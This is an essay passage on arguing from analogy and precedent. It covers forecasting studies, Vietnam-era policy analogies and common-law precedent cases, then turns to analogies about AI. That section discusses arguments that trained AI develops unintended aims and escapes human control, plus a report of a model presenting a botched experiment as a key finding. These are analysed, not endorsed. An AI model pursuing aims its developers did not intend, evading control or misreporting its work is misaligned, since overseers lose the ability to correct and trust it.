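An argument can convince people and still lead them to false conclusions. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested how accurately experts could identify the decisions made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between countries over water. The experts read descriptions of the conflicts and chose from several possible decisions. Random guessing would have been right about 28 per cent of the time.

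Experts who used their unaided judgement to forecast decisions in conflicts were right 32 per cent of the time. Other experts listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was to the one they were forecasting, and said which decision its outcome suggested. The researchers used the decision suggested by the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, and these forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

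The study doesn't establish that two analogies are better than one, because experts weren't randomly assigned to think of one or several. Those who came up with more may have known more about that kind of conflict, and the 60 per cent figure covers only experts who also had direct experience. The forecast itself came from the single closest analogy, not from a majority of them. The others may have helped by giving the expert something to compare it with, or they may only have been a sign of expertise. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign comparable experts to give one analogy or several.

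Eight conflicts is also a small sample, however many experts study them. The improvement from 32 to 46 per cent amounts to roughly one more conflict in eight forecast correctly. The method did better than unaided judgement but was still wrong more often than right on average. In similar tests, students who acted out the roles of the parties forecast about 60 per cent of the decisions correctly, without having to find any precedents.

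A later comparison by Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues, from 2015, found a smaller benefit. Structured analogies improved the accuracy of forecasts about special events by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement, while group discussion improved it by 54.4 per cent.

### Korea and Munich in 1965

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own precedents, often under pressure. In the 1992 book *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used precedents when they decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South in 1965. Khong used declassified documents and interviews with former officials.

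One precedent was the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. President Lyndon Johnson openly stated the generalisation he drew from it when he told reporters in July 1965, "We learned from Hitler at Munich that success only feeds the appetite of aggression."

The Korean War was a more detailed guide than Munich. It suggested that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country from a communist attack, but also that China might intervene if they went too far, as it had in 1950. Khong argues that these two lessons explain why Johnson chose to escalate gradually. Munich can't explain that choice, because a president who only wanted to stop aggression had several ways to do it, including much heavier bombing.

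George Ball, the under-secretary of state, attacked the comparison with Korea in a memorandum of October 1964. He pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, that South Korea had a stable government, and that its enemy had invaded openly across a border. South Vietnam had none of these advantages and faced an insurgency. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better precedent. His colleagues replied, among other things, that the French had fought as a colonial power.

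Officials might have chosen a policy and then looked for precedents to defend it. Khong answers that they also used the analogies in private, and that Korea fits the details of the policy they chose. This makes it more likely that the precedent influenced them, but a case study can't show what Johnson would have decided without the Korean War, or how often such reasoning goes wrong. Scholars study Vietnam partly because it ended so badly, and nobody has a matching list of decisions in which a precedent served officials well.

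Experiments can compare how people respond to the same crisis when it recalls different precedents, though only with invented crises. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked Stanford students what the United States should do about an imaginary country threatened by an aggressive neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version, which echoed the Second World War, recommended more intervention than the others, although they didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to that war. No sensible general rule would justify the difference, because details such as the name of a hall have no bearing on whether to intervene.

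## How one court decision governs later cases

In England, the United States and other common law systems, a court may have to follow an earlier decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. Lyndon Johnson, by contrast, could have dropped the lesson of Munich if he had come to think that it was the wrong lesson or that it didn't apply to Vietnam.

*Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* shows the difference between precedent and evidence. In 1931 an Adelaide doctor named Grant put on new woollen underpants and developed dermatitis so severe that the doctor treating him feared he might die. He sued the manufacturers, and the case reached the Privy Council in London in 1935. The judges needed evidence to decide whether the underpants had made him ill. The manufacturers had treated 4,737,600 garments by a similar process in six years, and their secretary couldn't remember a single complaint.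 Against this, the judges weighed where and when the rash began, and a test that found an irritant in another of the firm's garments. They concluded that someone at the factory had been careless. They also had to decide, as a question of law, whether the manufacturers owed any duty to a man who had bought their goods from a shop, and for this they relied on a single decision from three years earlier about a bottle of ginger beer.

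The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have over later cases. A decision has *theoretical* authority if there are good reasons to believe that the court got the law right, such as the judges' ability or the time they had. A later court that finds a mistake can disregard the decision, as a patient might disregard a good doctor who had misread a chart. A decision has *practical* authority if it helps to make the law what it is. A later court can't disregard such a decision merely because it finds a mistake, since the decision is part of the law that the court has to apply.

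The weakest step in Aristotle's argument about Thebes is the one from a single war to a rule about wars. A court following a precedent doesn't need that step, because it treats the earlier case as having practical authority, not as a sample that needs a second case to support it. The earlier case is still needed even if someone has stated the rule perfectly, because the rule would have no legal force without it.

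The events in the source case need not have happened. In the ginger beer case, the judges only had to decide whether the consumer would have a claim *if* her story were true. The parties settled before anyone had proved that there was a snail in the bottle. The decision still governs manufacturers, even though the case provides no evidence about ginger beer.

### Being bound and being persuaded

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in a 2008 paper that precedent in law mostly doesn't work by analogy. People drawing an analogy choose a source case that seems helpful and can replace it with a better one, but a judge doesn't choose a binding precedent. The precedent makes a difference mainly when the judge would otherwise have decided the other way.

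In December 1975 John Rimmer stumbled in his council flat in Liverpool, where a child's toys lay on the floor, and put his hand through a glass panel 3 millimetres thick. The trial judge held that every landlord must take reasonable steps to make a home reasonably safe before letting it. According to the Estates Gazette report, the Court of Appeal said that no court below the House of Lords could adopt this rule, "however desirable" it might be. The House of Lords had rejected a claim by a tenant's wife who fell through a dangerous floor in *Cavalier v Pope* (1906), and the Court of Appeal had no power to overrule that decision.

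American decisions could persuade an English or Scottish court but not bind it. In the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the ginger beer case, Lord Atkin praised a New York judgment about a defective car, but he was free to ignore it if he found its reasoning weak. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, says more generally that an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds its rationale unconvincing. The Scottish court that heard Mrs Donoghue's case before it reached the House of Lords had no such freedom. In 1929 it had rejected two claims about mice in ginger beer, and her lawyers admitted that her case was indistinguishable from those, so they needed a higher court that could say the earlier decisions were wrong.

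It is harder to explain why a court should have to follow a mistaken decision. One reason is that people form expectations from past decisions. Manufacturers and insurers plan around what courts have decided, whether or not the judges were right. This is a better reason than the common defence of consistency, which appeals to the fact that it seems unfair to treat two people differently when their cases are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consistency doesn't support repeating an error. If the first claimant got less than she deserved, giving the second too little doesn't help the first.

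### The snail, the crane and the lift

On 26 August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley. The bottle was dark glass, and she had already drunk some of the ginger beer when, by her account, a decomposed snail floated out. She had no contract with anyone, because her friend had paid. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that a manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care.

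Lord Atkin stated the law at two levels. The broad version required people to take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they ought to have in mind because their actions affect that person so closely and directly. The narrow version applied to manufacturers who know that carelessness could cause injury, and who sell products meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable possibility of examination on the way. He also warned against stating the law more widely than a case requires, and said that "the actual decision alone should carry authority".

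Later in 1932 the Court of Appeal decided *Farr v Butters*. A workman assembling a crane noticed that some of its cogwheels didn't fit and marked them with chalk, but he started using the crane before anyone had fixed them, and it killed him. The court rejected the claim against the makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the principle in *Donoghue* didn't apply because the workman could examine the crane and knew about the defects.

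The third case is the Court of Appeal's *Haseldine v. C. A. Daw and Son, Limited, and Others* (1941). Engineers had badly repaired a lift in a block of flats, and it fell to the bottom of its shaft and injured a visitor. The court held the engineers liable, although they had made nothing and sold him nothing. A 1905 decision of the same court had seemed to support the opposite result, because it rejected a van driver's claim against a wheelwright for a careless repair. But Lord Macmillan, in a passage of *Donoghue* printed in the Scottish Law Reports, had treated the van case as very different on its facts.

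Here are five ways to state how far the duty in *Donoghue* extends, from narrowest to widest, with the fit of each to the later cases:

| Who owes the duty | Underwear (1935): duty | Lift (1941): duty | Crane (1932): no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makers of drinks in sealed, opaque bottles | too narrow | too narrow | fits |
| 2. Makers of any product that the user has no reasonable chance to examine | fits | too narrow | fits |
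| 3. Makers and repairers of any such product | fits | fits | fits |
| 4. Makers and repairers of any article, whether or not the user can examine it | fits | fits | too wide |
| 5. Anyone who can foresee that carelessness might injure somebody | fits | fits | too wide |

Dr Grant's opponents argued for something close to the first version. They said that *Donoghue* was about things people swallow, and that its bottle was sealed, while the underpants had travelled in paper packets that any shopkeeper could open. The Privy Council rejected both distinctions because the underpants reached the wearer with the same hidden defect they had when they left the factory.

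The fourth version comes from Lord Tomlin's dissent in *Donoghue*. He said that if Mrs Donoghue won, every "manufacturer or repairer of any article" must owe a duty to everyone who might legitimately use it, and that the courts could not logically stop short of this. He was right that the duty would reach repairers, but the courts did stop short of his version by excluding dangers that the user had found or could have been expected to find.

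The lift case shows only that the duty isn't limited to makers. It doesn't show that the narrower rules are false, because a maker of bottled drinks still owes a duty to the people who drink them. The crane case does refute the fourth and fifth versions, because they imply a duty that the court denied.

These later cases also differ from the canals that could have tested a theory about Suez, because the judges in *Haseldine* decided whether repairers owed a duty, while nobody could decide whether a canal would pay for itself. If the judges had followed the van case and stopped at the second version, the third would have been wrong. *Donoghue* alone didn't settle which of the two was the law.

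Even the third version needed revising. John Rimmer knew the glass was dangerously thin and had complained about it, but an official told him that it was standard and nothing could be done. The Court of Appeal held that knowing about a danger defeats a claim only if the injured person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. Rimmer could not reasonably have moved out or replaced the panel. In 1992 the courts took the same view of a tenant who fell down badly built steps, according to isurv's *Targett v Torfaen Borough Council*.

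### A rule that later courts can narrow

Philosophers of law disagree about what the first decision establishes. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, whose introduction to legal reasoning appeared in 2021, think it establishes a rule. Later courts should apply that rule as the first court stated it, even when they dislike the result, unless they have both the power to overrule it and good reason to do so. On this view, a precedent works much like a statute, and judges need no special skill in spotting similarities between cases.

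The main difficulty for this view is that courts *distinguish* precedents. In the strict sense, this means declining to follow a precedent although the new case falls under its rule, by pointing to some further difference. The crane case isn't a clear example, since Lord Atkin's narrow version already excluded it. Rimmer's case is. The rule that the House of Lords had approved in *Cavalier v Pope* was that a landlord who lets a dangerous house is not liable for accidents in it. Liverpool council had let a dangerous flat, but it had also designed and built the flat, whereas Mr Pope had only let the house. So the Court of Appeal found for Rimmer. Writing $D$ for "lets a dangerous home", $B$ for "designed or built it" and $N$ for "is not liable", the court replaced

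$$D\rightarrow N\qquad\text{with}\qquad D\wedge\neg B\rightarrow N.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two requirements for doing this. The new rule must keep all the conditions of the old one, and it must still give the right result in the old case. The rule about builders meets both, since Mrs Cavalier would still have lost. But if *Cavalier* made a rule, it is odd that a court that cannot repeal the rule could add an exception to it.

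The philosopher Joseph Raz replied that distinguishing is a limited power to amend the law, because a lower court can only narrow a rule, and only in ways that leave the earlier result standing. The Encyclopedia objects that lawyers don't usually think of distinguishing as changing the law. They think the law had unstated exceptions all along. Alexander and Sherwin hold that a court that adds an exception has partly overruled the precedent, whatever the court calls it. Their view is consistent, but it implies that lower courts exceed their powers whenever they distinguish a higher court's rule, which they do routinely.

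The rule can also be hard to find. Judgments are long and rarely state a single official rule, and when one does, later courts aren't bound by its exact words. Lord Atkin alone gave two versions of the rule. The Encyclopedia doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because courts have to interpret statutes too, and a rule can be vague.

In a 1996 article, Scott Brewer gave an account of how lawyers find it. They start with a doubtful case, such as the lift, and guess a rule that would explain the earlier decisions and settle the new one, which Brewer called an *analogy-warranting rule*. They test it against other decided cases, ask whether there is a good reason for it, revise it if necessary, and then apply it by deduction. The procedure resembles the reconstruction of the Panama argument, except that binding decisions constrain the result even if the court would have decided them differently.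 In the lift case, a lawyer might start with Lord Tomlin's rule, find that the crane case contradicts it, and move to the third version. The reason for that version would be that people who use a lift depend on the repairer's work and can't check it.

Lloyd Weinreb thought Brewer had the order backwards. Countless rules would fit a handful of cases, so a lawyer must already have seen which likeness matters before proposing one. Brewer accepted that the first guess takes imagination and that no procedure can produce it. But he separated how somebody thinks of a rule from whether the rule survives testing. The crane case counts against Lord Tomlin's rule however a lawyer came up with the rule.

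### Reasons on each side

On another view, which Lamond defends, a precedent settles that the reasons for one side outweighed those for the other on the facts of that case, without laying down a rule. Later courts have to treat that judgment as correct, but they can still ask whether a new fact changes the balance, which explains how they can distinguish a new case from the precedent.

Horty (2025), in *The logic of precedent*, turns this idea into a formal model. Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon had given an earlier version in *A factor based definition of precedential constraint*. The model describes a case by its *factors*, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A simplified version of *Donoghue* has five:

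| For the consumer | For the maker |
|---|---|
| $c_1$: the maker meant the product for people like the claimant | $m_1$: there was no contract between them |
| $c_2$: the claimant had no reasonable chance to find the defect | $m_2$: such products are not normally dangerous |
| $c_3$: carelessness could foreseeably cause injury | |

The consumer won because of $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. If $\prec$ means "is outweighed by", the decision established that

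$$\{m_1,m_2\}\prec\{c_1,c_2,c_3\}.$$

Suppose a later case has the same factors, and the court finds for the maker because there was no contract. That decision would imply that $\{c_1,c_2,c_3\}\prec\{m_1\}$. But if $m_1$ and $m_2$ together did not outweigh the consumer's reasons, $m_1$ alone cannot. The two decisions would contradict each other, so under the model the later court may not decide this way.

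In the crane case, $c_2$ was missing, and the workman knew about the defect, which was a new factor for the makers, $m_3$. When the court found for the makers on this ground, it established that $\{c_1,c_3\}\prec\{m_3\}$. This doesn't contradict *Donoghue*, so the court was free to decide as it did, but it could also have found for the workman's family. Either choice would have added to the ordering and left later courts with less freedom.

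Suppose a court finds for one side because of a set of factors $U$, although the set $M$ favours the other side. The decision establishes $V\prec W$, meaning that $W$ outweighs $V$, for every $V$ contained in $M$ and every $W$ that contains $U$. A later court may decide as it likes, provided that adding its decision to the existing ordering does not rank the same two sets of factors both ways.

Horty had also proved, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that this model is equivalent to one in which courts make rules and later courts may modify them, as long as the modified rules still fit the earlier decisions. So courts can distinguish precedents even if precedents make rules, provided that courts may narrow the rules in this way. The remaining questions are whether courts have such a power and which description fits their practice better. Horty prefers to say that courts build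 up a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time.

On any account based on reasons, a precedent may bind too weakly. No two cases are exactly alike, so a judge who thinks *Donoghue* was wrong could seize on any difference, such as the colour of the bottle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the court must first accept that *Donoghue* was right, and may rely on a difference only if it gives a better reason against liability than the facts of *Donoghue* did, which the colour of the bottle does not. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons, because they would have to judge how much a new fact matters while assuming that a decision they consider mistaken was correct. This seems a real problem in close cases, but the Privy Council easily dismissed the paper packets. The formal model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts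 as a factor before applying it.

Case law can also contain contradictions. In 1869 a court allowed a claim by a woman injured by a hairwash that her husband had bought for her. In 1912 two judges refused to follow that decision in a case where a lamp had burst and injured its user. Lord Buckmaster, the other dissenter in *Donoghue*, said of the hairwash case that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long". In his original model, Horty assumes that past decisions are consistent with one another. In a 2025 paper, Ilaria Canavotto generalises the model to case law that already contains conflicts.

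### Seeing the likeness first

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949, reissued 2013) describes how a judge first sees that two cases are alike, then states the rule that the earlier case is supposed to contain, and then applies that rule to the new case. In Levi's view, the rule was never complete in the first case, because it changes as courts apply it. Weinreb (second edition, 2016) goes further and holds that a judge can be justified in relying on the likeness without finding a rule behind it.

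One of Weinreb's examples is an 1896 New York case about the theft of $160 from a passenger's locked cabin on a steamboat. Innkeepers had to compensate guests for such thefts even if the innkeeper hadn't been careless. The court held that steamboat owners had to do the same for passengers, because a steamboat with cabins was in effect a floating inn. Weinreb thought that anyone with ordinary experience of travel, and a lawyer's knowledge of which facts tend to matter, could see the resemblance.

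But the court had to deal with its own version of Harry, because railway passengers also slept on the journey, in berths, and could recover stolen money only by proving that the railway had been careless. The court explained that a cabin is a private room like one in a hotel, while a berth is open to the carriage. That explanation applies to other cabins and berths, so the court had committed itself to something general. Weinreb could reply that no rule told the court to care more about privacy than about movement, and that people need a sense of likeness to apply any rule. This is right, and close to what Wisdom said about mobile homes. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, Stevens (2016) also rejects rule-based theories, calling them untenable.

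An account based on perceived likeness has more trouble explaining why a precedent binds a judge who doesn't see the likeness, or who sees it but thinks the first case was wrong. Lord Buckmaster thought Mrs Donoghue should lose and that the hairwash case didn't help her. But the House of Lords then treated its own decisions as binding, so in a later case about a snail in a bottle, he would have had to find for the consumer.

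## Arguments from precedent about new AI systems and their risks

A precedent for AI is only evidence, and doesn't bind people who argue about AI in the way that *Donoghue* bound English judges. There are also many precedents to choose from. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, listed 55 comparisons in a 2023 review and described disputes over internet law in which the choice of comparison had affected the outcome. Many comparisons just make an unfamiliar technology easier to picture, but people also use them to support alarming or reassuring predictions. Either kind of prediction needs a generalisation that covers both the precedent and AI.

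### Human evolution and unintended aims

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people who built a superhuman AI would by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Robin Hanson's critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases the part of the argument that rests on human evolution. If you know that natural selection shaped a mind, you still know little about what that mind will want in new surroundings. Someone who knew only how our ancestors evolved could hardly have foreseen that people would want ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener with almost no calories) or sex with contraception. Likewise, we can't predict what an AI will want long after its training.

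The source case is the evolution of humans, and the target is the training of AI. In both, a process repeatedly adjusts a mind according to how it behaves, and the mind later acts in conditions that did not occur during that process. The feature projected from humans to AI is that the mind ends up with aims the process did not select for.

Training an AI model differs from evolution in several known ways. Developers can examine a model, change its training and try again, while nobody supervised evolution. The traits that natural selection favoured kept changing with the climate and the competition, while a developer can reward the same behaviour throughout training. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

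The missing generalisation, in a defensible form, is that if a process selects minds by how they behave in one range of conditions, some of their aims will conflict with what it selected for once conditions change. Evolution is one instance of this, however many species we list, because the same process shaped them all. Dog breeding is another, and it is more like AI development than evolution is, because breeders choose what to reward. They bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and many sheepdogs also chase cars and nip at the heels of running children. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an example from AI. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the far right.

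These cases support the generalisation, but the book's conclusion also requires the conflicting aims to matter so much, and the AI to be so capable, that people can't correct it. Humans have arguably escaped the process that made them, but sheepdogs have not escaped their breeders, and the agent in the video game was harmless.

Pope (2023), the best-known critic of the evolution analogy, objected to a related conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Some people had used evolution to predict that AI's abilities would suddenly leap ahead of anything its training was putting in. Human abilities made a similar leap when civilisation took off in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes that leap to the removal of a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. Almost everything an animal learned used to die with it, but once people could pass on large amounts of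 knowledge, each generation could build on the last. AI developers don't have this bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training a single big model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from a class of similar past cases, because we usually understand the mechanism in the past case and it rarely applies directly to AI. Pope had imagined a carmaker called EVO-Inc that used landmines as hubcaps. He answered Mowshowitz that EVO-Inc only looks similar to other carmakers, and that what happens to it is no guide to what will happen to them because the causes are completely different.

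Pope's demand closely resembles Hesse's causal condition, and he seems mostly right about the sudden leap. His account of its cause is open to doubt, since many animals teach their young or learn by imitation, so the bottleneck was never complete. AI has also changed since 2023. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents can keep notes from one task to the next, so systems work out more outside training. But his objection is much weaker against the argument about aims. According to that argument, human aims diverged because selection acted on behaviour in limited conditions, and AI training has that feature too.

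*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues instead that we now have much more direct evidence of how AI systems behave outside their training conditions. If so, the analogy with evolution may become redundant, as the analogy with gravity did once there was a theorem about hollow shells. To test whether the conflict between aims grows or shrinks with capability, a good experiment would give models of varying capability a known aim in training, then vary how far the new conditions depart from the old ones. But researchers could run it only on existing models, so they would still have to argue from those to more capable ones.

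### Nuclear deterrence and superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the rivalry over AI with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out the reasoning. A state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore probably threaten to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack, and the threat alone might stop it.

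The nuclear and AI cases both involve a few powerful states, a technology that could be decisive, and the ability of each side to hurt the other. But mutual assured destruction deters states from using weapons they already have, by threatening to destroy the country that uses them, while the AI version would deter states from building the technology, by threatening to wreck the project.

This difference affects how certain the punishment has to be. Suppose that a state would gain $V$ if its attempt succeeded and lose $C$ if a rival stopped it, and that the rival would notice and stop it with probability $p$. If holding back costs nothing, the threat deters the state only when $pC>(1-p)V$, which means

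$$p>\frac{V}{V+C}.$$

A 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter a state that would lose ten times what it hopes to gain. If the loss from sabotage would be only a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be above 91 per cent. A state that thought superintelligence would make it supreme might well risk losing a few data centres.

A closer source case is what states did when a rival was trying to build its first nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention past plans for preventive strikes themselves. These are six of the best-known cases:

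| Nuclear programme | What a rival did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The United States did not attack. | first test in 1949 |
| China | American officials considered a strike and sounded out Moscow, but did not attack. | first test in 1964 |
| Iraq | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981. | Iraq started a larger secret programme, which ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | The United States planned a strike in 1994 but negotiated. | first test in 2006 |
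| Syria | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007. | no weapon |
| Iran | A cyberattack discovered in 2010 wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. | the programme continued, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 |

All six cases fit the generalisation that a state will sabotage a dangerous rival's project *if it can do so without much risk of a major war*. The bombed states could not retaliate on a scale their attackers were unwilling to face. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the generalisation covers them. A cyberattack might carry less risk than a bomb. The United States reportedly tried one against North Korea's nuclear programme after that country's first nuclear test, but failed.

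The cases also give little support to the idea that the threat would be enough. Iraq, Syria and Iran all went ahead despite having a capable enemy nearby. Libya fits the idea better, since it gave up its programme in 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, although it also wanted relief from sanctions.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by saying that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage projects they saw as threats to their survival, and that stabilising measures could help manage this impulse. The nuclear cases make such threats plausible, but whether the threats would restrain anyone depends on $p$, which governments could investigate. For example, two allies could test how long one takes to notice a large training run that the other is hiding. If a government announced which projects it would sabotage and a rival then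 visibly slowed down, that would also be informative.

### Electricity and slow diffusion

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. One of their precedents is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet for nearly forty years electricity did little for productivity. Many factory owners had replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

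Both electricity and AI are useful in almost every industry, and users of either may have to reorganise their work to get the full benefit. The generalisation is that technologies of this kind take decades to raise productivity much.

The generalisation that new technologies can take decades to raise productivity is supported by more cases than most generalisations about AI. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but economic historians put its largest effect on British productivity after 1850. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

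Electricity also needed power stations, cables and motors, while AI reaches its users through computers and networks they already have. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers an opposing precedent in the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers, many with modems, and telephone cables already connected the world. AI had a similar start, since factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and huge amounts of text were already in digital form. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

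A technology can reach most people in a few years and still take decades to change how businesses work. The web is a good precedent for how fast people start using something, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the slower change in businesses. Thirty years after Amazon opened, online sales still made up only about a sixth of American retail.

More seriously, the delay with AI may have a different cause. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) observed that models had matched industry experts on a test of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic effects remained muted. It attributed this to the tests, which favour tidy tasks with clear answers. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models the organisation's own work in October, and the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Such work still has to be redone or corrected,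 so an employer has no reason yet to reorganise around the models.

If that is why firms are slow, the delay could end quickly once the models are good enough. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rise from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

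Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Epoch is a small organisation of AI specialists, and that a hospital or a bank would take much longer to hand even an easy task over to AI. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by picking tasks that AI already does to a professional standard and measuring how long ordinary firms take to change their procedures. A delay of many years would support the comparison with electricity.

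Narayanan and Kapoor have also limited the precedent's scope. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. They agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if someone soon developed and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence. So the disagreement was partly about whether that will happen soon, and the history of factories has little bearing on that question.

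### From mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the essay "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him as saying that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are a couple of years away, or possibly only a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* adds the prediction that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field.

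The source case is impressive. In November, for example, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof. AI research has much in common with mathematics. Both involve long chains of reasoning, people do most of the work in text and code, and the same AI models can attempt both.

But a program can check a finished mathematical proof, while testing an idea about how to train AI takes experiments that use expensive chips and give noisy results. Patel knows this matters. In the introduction to his interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, he points out that a correct scientific idea can take decades or longer to confirm. Copernicus was right that the planets go round the sun, but his circular orbits predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system.

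Earlier in the year, Patel had made a general claim while interviewing Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos. He said that whatever was happening in mathematics would tell us "what will happen to the rest of the world". The same interview contains a counterexample, in which success in mathematics did not predict success elsewhere. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected the medal to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

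A more defensible claim is that once AI overtakes experts in one field where computers can check the answers, it will soon do so in others. AI overtook experts earlier in chess and Go, where a program can score the result, but being strong at chess did not make a program better at anything else. Today's models are much more general, so their skills might carry over more. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about this. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that skills learned on checkable tasks do carry over to other tasks, while Patel suggested that the need for checking means the models are not really general. Performance differs even between checkable fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering,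 behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the target case directly. They gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, adjusted for how slow its method was, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still failed to match it, so models had trouble carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them.

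In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. In the October tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited answer length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and then reported this as a key finding about the models it was testing.

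Other evidence supports this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 studies that AI agents carried out over twelve weeks. The studies scored higher than human papers on rigour, but only 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of human papers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, and that the overestimate is growing.

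This is good evidence about AI research in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Models were also far behind professional mathematicians not long before they started solving famous problems, so a similar report on mathematics might have looked just as discouraging. AI systems are also getting better at research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which people were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

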